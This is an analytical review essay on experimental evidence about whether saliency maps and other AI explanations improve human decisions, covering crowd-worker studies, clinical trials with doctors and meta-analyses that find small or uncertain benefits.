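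The gain of up to four points over the score alone is one of the better results for saliency maps. But people also outperformed the program by at least about six points when using maps made without the classifier, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from something other than learning how the classifier works. Perhaps any highlighting of the main object makes people look at it more carefully.

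On ordinary photographs of dogs, people shown the confidence score did worse than the program, with or without maps. Only people shown similar pictures did better than the program, at 82.9 percent compared with 81.1 percent. Most people know what a cauldron looks like, but few can tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter, and a map that highlights the dog's body doesn't show them the difference.

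Similar pictures give people something to compare with the photograph. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the similar pictures showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph didn't have. Grad-CAM, by contrast, often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's suggestion, which Müller cites, that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify a prediction. Similar pictures don't help when the wrong class looks almost the same as the right one, which may be why they did harm on the altered dog photographs.

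Knowing how the method works may not be enough to make maps useful. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0 percent right, and the six who used similar pictures got 76.7 percent. The groups were tiny, but these results don't suggest that expertise makes up for what a map leaves out.

### Believing wrong predictions

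*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones using only the explanation. Each study had fifty crowd workers. They saw a photograph and the explanation for the model's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, so they couldn't rely on their own knowledge of birds or objects.

When shown Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds, participants believed 72 percent of the network's correct predictions and 67 percent of its wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 71 and 55 percent. The maps gave participants some indication of whether the network was right, but very little for birds.

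Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias and say that explanations tend to make people believe predictions. Their study doesn't establish that explanations have this effect, because no group did the task without them. They argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, but it could have shown whether people lean towards believing a model anyway. The study shows only that the maps didn't stop people from believing wrong predictions.

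In a harder task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the one for the correct class. Guessing would give 25 percent. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people chose correctly 71 percent of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26 percent of the time when it was wrong. These maps therefore helped people identify the correct class only when the network had already predicted it.

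Participants still valued explanations highly. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the largest margin for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Finding disease and seeing it where there is none

Doctors know much more about their images than crowd workers know about birds, so they might make better use of a saliency map. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested whether heatmaps help doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the backs of patients' eyes on a five-step scale. They read the photographs in three conditions: without help, with a chart of the model's predicted grades, and with both the chart and an integrated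 gradients heatmap.

| | Patients with at least moderate disease whom doctors caught | Other patients whom doctors correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came with the predicted grades. In a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have at least moderate disease, adding heatmaps to the grades would catch about one more patient and cause about five more false alarms, if the small differences in the table were real. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so neither effect is certain.

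The exact grades showed a clearer trade-off. Grades with heatmaps made doctors more accurate for patients who had the disease and less accurate for patients who didn't. Since the lowest grade means no disease, every wrong grade for a healthy eye is an overdiagnosis. This may be because software often rescales each map to its own maximum, so even the map of a healthy retina can have bright spots that look worrying.

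*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract of the same study, covers a slightly different set of doctors and images. For eyes with disease, the doctors graded correctly 47.5 percent of the time without help, 56.9 percent with the model's predicted grades, and 61.5 percent with both predicted grades and heatmaps. The model alone was correct 57.5 percent of the time. Each of the doctors' figures has a margin of error of more than five points, but the pattern suggests that doctors with heatmaps did more than copy the model.

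Taly and colleagues also report that for most images the heatmaps added nothing to the predicted grades. They helped when the model was unsure about an eye with some disease, when the photograph was poor, and when the eye had a feature of advanced disease that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. In the last case, the heatmap works as its supporters hope, because a doctor who is shown a scar can recognise it at once. But a clinic can't show heatmaps only for diseased eyes, because it doesn't yet know which eyes are diseased.

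In other specialities, maps have improved doctors' accuracy little beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to judge the grade of brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that the neurosurgeons were correct 82.5 percent of the time without help, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map is not statistically significant and amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. The maps changed some doctors' minds, but 31 percent of those changes were wrong.

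In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to decide from each of 18 photographs whether the person had one of five genetic syndromes that affect the shape of the face, or none. The geneticists answered first alone and then with the AI's predicted probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and a score for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered to the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI classified two-thirds of them correctly.

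| Change after seeing the AI's output | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Accuracy overall | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right (five-point scale) | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (five-point scale) | −0.06 | −0.15 |

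The AI's errors misled both groups about equally. The geneticists with maps rightly lost slightly more confidence when the AI was wrong, but they didn't make more correct diagnoses. In a clinic, that doubt could still be useful if it led a doctor to order a genetic test. The groups were so small, though, that the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Whether maps protect doctors from a bad model

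Regulators have asked for explanations partly so that doctors can catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They reviewed the cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the participants were right 73 percent of the time.

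Each participant then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

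| Change from accuracy without AI | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, people with heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than people without them. The confidence intervals of the two gains overlap widely, so this difference may be due to chance. With the biased model, heatmaps reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

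The 95 percent confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the damage or added to it. Even at the top of that range, a doctor would have done better without the biased model.

The heatmaps didn't work well as a warning because a doctor would have to notice that the heatmap marked the bones, realise that low bone density is a sign of old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. She would also have to do this for a patient who might really have pneumonia.

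More accurate saliency maps might not stop people from following wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the flaws of saliency methods can't account for this result. In another experiment, Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

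More detailed explanations can make people's decisions worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer diagnoses, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location to both together. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate than with the simplest AI display, and they found the explanations harder to understand, but their trust didn't change.

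In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers, more than half of them students, looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. They saw a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis, and could change their minds at each step. The model had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong. It also didn't improve students' accuracy when the patient had a fracture or other problem.

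Those exceptions cover many of the cases that matter most. A hospital can't switch off the feedback for the X-rays the AI gets wrong, because it doesn't know which they are. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was reasonable given how poor the model was, but trusting the AI less in general doesn't help a radiographer identify which answers to reject.

These results fit a pattern that Müller found across studies. Maps usually helped with tasks about the image, such as diagnosis, only when the AI was right, and with tasks about the AI only when it was wrong. An engineer asked to find errors can use a strange map as a clue, while a doctor diagnosing a patient seems more likely to use the map as support for the AI's answer.

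### Why so many medical studies report benefits

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, they classified 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. Although about two-thirds of these studies were positive, this doesn't necessarily mean that explanations improve diagnosis two-thirds of the time.

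But the count doesn't consistently separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's. It lists the neurosurgeons' trial as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, although the AI's prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 points. The count also combines heatmaps with other explanations, such as similar cases and medical concepts. Discussing heatmaps separately, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that they often improve doctors' opinions of an AI but rarely improve their diagnoses, particularly in well-controlled studies.

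Most of the studies are also small, with 33 of the 51 having ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias. Just six explicitly tested whether explanations make people safer when the AI is wrong. Two of those found a benefit, and both used a display designed to make doctors think critically.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for these tests. Twenty-four of 33 studies found that explanations increased trust, but more trust is only good if the model is reliable. Summaries can also overstate how favourable users' opinions are. The review lists the geneticists' study among those with favourable views of saliency maps, but Sümer and colleagues write that the geneticists liked the AI's predictions and were sceptical of the explanations.

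Some of the most positive results come from studies that compare the same doctors before and after they see the AI's output. Ud Din and colleagues mention two with better diagnoses after heatmaps, one with nine clinicians and one with four, and rate both as having a high risk of bias. Suppose that three radiologists read a set of scans alone, then read them again with predictions and maps, and make fewer mistakes. There are several possible reasons:

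- They may have followed the AI's predictions and ignored the maps.
- They may have noticed more simply because they looked at each scan twice.
- The maps may have shown them something they had missed.

To separate these, the researchers would need one group that sees only predictions at the second reading and another that reads the scans twice without help. Even then, three radiologists would be too few to show how others would perform.

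The same problem arises in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), where Nady, Salem and colleagues write that explainable AI combined with feedback from radiologists significantly improves results. Their best models classified 99 percent of test images correctly. A radiologist who copied such a model's answers would score 99 percent on those images without looking at a map, so a high score for radiologists who have both the answers and the map is almost no evidence of whether the map helped.

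The effect in working hospitals is even less clear. Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical practice. In one, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency doctors AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors didn't change their diagnoses. In another, Liu and colleagues found that grading of narrowed neck arteries improved significantly at three medical centres. The two studies involved different diseases, image types and AI systems, so the maps may have had little to do with the difference in results.

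### Where maps are more promising

Maps are more likely to help when a person can recognise the evidence but would probably overlook it, as with the laser scars in the retinopathy study. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) goes further with a model that calculates a map of the evidence for disease as part of making its prediction. Ophthalmologists saw boxes around the regions that counted most. The researchers chose photographs so that the model was wrong about a quarter of them, which made the test demanding. The improvement in speed and accuracy is for the whole system, so it doesn't by itself show how much the boxes contributed.

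The design of the map may also matter. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 16 clinicians by Famiglini and colleagues, in which maps of a network's lower-level features led to more accurate diagnoses than maps of its higher-level features. The study is small, but it is a reason not to judge every saliency map by the results for one method.

Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which highlighting words improved people's accuracy at judging film reviews, spotting fake reviews and answering questions. Words are easier to check than patches of pixels, because a reader can see at once whether "terrible" is a good reason to call a review negative. However, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting improved results by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. This helps only if the AI is right more often than the person when the two disagree.

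Teaching is a more promising use, because learners don't have to decide whether to trust a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues mention that saliency maps can help teach people to distinguish butterflies. A learner might guess the species, then see the correct name with a map that highlights a spot on the wing. Because the name is already known to be correct, the map can't persuade the learner to accept a wrong answer. A later test on new butterflies without AI would show whether the learner can find the spot. The results should be compared with those of learners who saw the correct names without maps.

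Colin and colleagues' experiment with leaves came close to this, because some maps helped people predict the classifier's answers for new leaves. If a classifier is nearly always right, learning to predict its answers is almost the same as learning to identify the leaves. A teacher could also check the maps before using them, whereas a doctor with a new patient has no one to check the map first. If the maps highlighted similar parts of two classes, as they did with the foxes, the teacher could add a sentence about what to look for, such as the shape of the ears.

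## What the studies show when taken together

To combine the experiments on explanations, some reviewers count how many found a benefit, and others average the effect sizes.

### Counting the results for saliency maps

Müller reviewed 68 saliency-map experiments, 47 of which compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. Among those 47, Müller found a positive effect in 55.3 percent, no effect in 70.2 percent and a negative effect in 29.8 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because one experiment can count in several categories. For example, an experiment would count in all three if maps helped people predict a classifier's errors, made no difference to how well they predicted its correct answers, and slowed them down throughout.

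An experiment needs only one favourable comparison to count as showing a benefit, so 55.3 percent isn't the chance that a saliency map will help. Experiments with more comparisons also have more chances to find a benefit. Even if maps had no effect, an experiment with ten independent comparisons would find at least one significant benefit about 22 percent of the time. Only 52.9 percent of the 68 experiments reported any statistical analysis, so some of the benefits may never have been tested for significance. The "no effect" results aren't conclusive either, since small experiments often miss real effects.

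Müller therefore looked at how the experiments differed, and the task mattered most. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the image, and they helped most consistently when people were looking for biases. Some of the evidence for this is weak. Müller includes interviews in which developers described how they use maps, and the 2020 study of dog-breed classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues, in which every participant saw maps. The husky experiment by Colin and colleagues is better evidence because it had a group without maps.

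Two experiments reported that saliency maps helped people judge everyday pictures, but only in comparison with random guessing or randomly chosen parts of the image. Maps did no better on harder pictures. In two studies of teaching, however, people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar classes apart were more accurate on a later test.

### How much explanations add on average

Haag's meta-analysis covers 27 articles on feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. It includes only decisions with a right or wrong answer, and leaves out tasks in which people predict what a model will do. Its averages therefore provide little evidence on whether explanations help people find a model's faults, the task for which Müller found saliency maps most useful.

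To combine scores from different tasks, Haag converts each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD), the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation. The last column below uses an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| People with AI and explanations, compared with | SMD | 95 percent interval | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
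| People with AI only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| People with AI only, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 points |
| People with AI only, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 points |

An SMD of 0.09 means that a group that gets 75 percent right with the AI's predictions alone would get about 76 percent right with explanations added. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small effect. Few experiments are that large, so a single null result can't rule out an effect of this size.

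Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The effect was not significant in the studies at low risk of bias. When Haag left out only the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. Common problems were unclear random assignment and removing participants after the experiment had started. However, in the comparison with people without AI, the low-risk studies had the larger effect.

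Feature attributions, which saliency maps display, had an average effect of 0.11. Similar examples had 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the circumstances. The comparison with AI gives only limited support for this, because most of the unexplained variation came from five of the 68 results. The other 63 averaged 0.10 and varied little more than chance would predict, so most explanations in these studies seem to have had about the same small effect.

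Schemmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from nine articles. People performed better with AI predictions and explanations than without AI, but adding explanations to the predictions had no significant effect. Haag reports that their estimate of this added effect was about as small as the new one and probably missed significance because they had so few articles. The two analyses share some studies, so the newer one is more an update than an independent confirmation.

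Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, almost exactly Haag's figure. The gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But the comparison group had no AI, and the systems that gave explanations may also have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

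### Explanations combined with feedback

In most experiments, participants never find out whether their answers were right, so they can't learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to test whether this lack of feedback matters. They compared the combined performance of the person and AI with that of whichever did better alone.

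People and AI together did worse by 0.31 when people had explanations but no feedback. They did better by 0.30 when people had both, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

This idea is plausible, but little evidence supports it so far. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and only four of those also gave explanations. None of them varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

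The comparison also can't show that the explanations caused the improvement. In one of the four studies, by Bansal and colleagues, participants outperformed both unaided people and the AI, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. Separating the effect of explanations from that of feedback would require an experiment with four groups: one given both, one given only explanations, one given only feedback, and one given neither.

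Even if the combination works, it wouldn't be available to some users. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Why the gains are small

**People can't check the answer.** *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

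The same display can let users verify an answer in one task but not in another. For example, users can verify Einstein's birthplace by reading a highlighted sentence that states it in a trusted source. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't establish whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may have hated everything else.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification:

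| | Person and AI together beat both alone | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 3 | 21 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they classified the studies when the results were already known. The five successes involved mazes and questions answered in text, not saliency maps of images.

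Some results for saliency maps do fit the account. For example, heatmaps pointed eye doctors to laser scars that they could check for themselves. The account also predicts that making a map more accurate won't help much if people still can't check the answer. Müller found that even badly distorted maps rarely reduced performance.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decision-making. An engineer looking for faults doesn't need to verify each answer, which would explain why Müller found more benefits in tasks about the AI itself.

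**Many people don't look closely at explanations.** In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. Some also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had mattered to the AI, given as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. For one student, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of participants missed it. In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

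The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about twice as long on the advice when the AI disagreed with them.

Text explanations seem to have made people easier to persuade without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. People spent four times as long on the advice when it came with a text as when it had no explanation, and they were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But among those without experience of AI, 77 percent of people given a text switched when the AI was right, and 73 percent switched when it was wrong. This suggests that inattention was not the main problem, though the groups were small and the analysis was exploratory. A text also takes longer to read, so the extra time may not reflect closer attention.

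The evidence is better for designs that make people think for themselves. According to Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. One of the designs asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first may help even if people don't read the explanation more carefully.

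**The display doesn't suit the task.** Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when a display presents information in the form the task requires. A saliency map shows location, so it should help when the difficulty is knowing where to look. In an experiment Müller describes, experienced chess players chose moves with the help of maps. One kind of map helped, but two others made them play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

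The theory also predicts that bad maps will harm performance mainly in tasks that depend on location. Distorted maps rarely mattered in the experiments Müller reviewed, but in a visual inspection task, people shown misplaced highlights did worse than people shown no highlights. Müller also found that maps worked better than ordinary ones when they came with information about what the network had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar example images. This was true in every study that tried it, though some of the advantage may arise because researchers design experiments to show off a new method.

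"Fit" can explain any result after the fact if researchers judge whether a map suited a task by whether it helped. Müller had to infer from the published descriptions what each task required, and acknowledges that this left room for interpretation. In a stricter test, researchers would first classify the tasks and displays, then predict which combinations will work.

**The prediction alone helps a lot.** Explanations may therefore have little to add. Guo and colleagues propose checking how much an explanation could add before running an experiment. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information about each case, then how much of that gain people already achieve without the explanation.

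In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Using real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated that making the best use of each patient's information would raise the score by about 25 percent over treating every patient the same. On their own, LIME and SHAP explanations carried less information about the right decision than similar past cases did.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same among people who also saw neutral explanations, but lower among those whose explanations came from a language model instructed to be either more persuasive or less persuasive.

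But 56 of the 80 didn't beat the AI, so they had room to improve. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people using generative AI did worse, by 0.35, than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The strong control group therefore accounts for why explanations add much less than predictions do, but not for why they achieve so little of the remaining possible improvement. To improve further, people would have to recognise which predictions are wrong, and that depends most on whether they can check the answer.

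### Who and what researchers have tested

In Müller's review, at least 61.8 percent of the experiments used laypeople, only 8.8 percent used experts in the subject of the images, and 16.2 percent didn't describe their participants. In 69.1 percent, anyone could easily classify the images. People who can already see that a picture shows a lighthouse have little use for a saliency map to identify it, so null results with such pictures are weak evidence about whether maps help in radiology. They are better evidence about whether maps help people understand the AI.

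The same problem affects research on overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Measures to improve reliance, including explanations, worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices might respond differently from professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from generative AI than other participants did, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The experiments with doctors also found little benefit from saliency maps.

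Many researchers who propose explanation methods don't test them with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. Suh and colleagues read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original total, had tested an explanation method with people.

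The true share is almost certainly higher. The list of search phrases left out "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment. Many abstracts also don't mention the paper's experiments with people, which is why Müller stopped relying on abstracts in one database. In addition, some of the 18,254 papers don't propose an explanation method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which is probably a better guide to prominent research. Only one in five of those papers tested explanations with users.

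Many of the 128 tests were poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others tested students instead of the pilots or doctors the explanations were meant for. Some used tests that a method could pass without helping anyone make a better decision, such as asking participants whether an explanation was "explainable" or comparing it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

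Partial dependence plots and dashboards have even less evidence behind them. Müller covers only saliency maps, and Haag reports no separate results for either tool. A bank therefore can't use the average gain of 0.09 to judge whether a partial dependence plot would help its analysts find a fault in a loan model.
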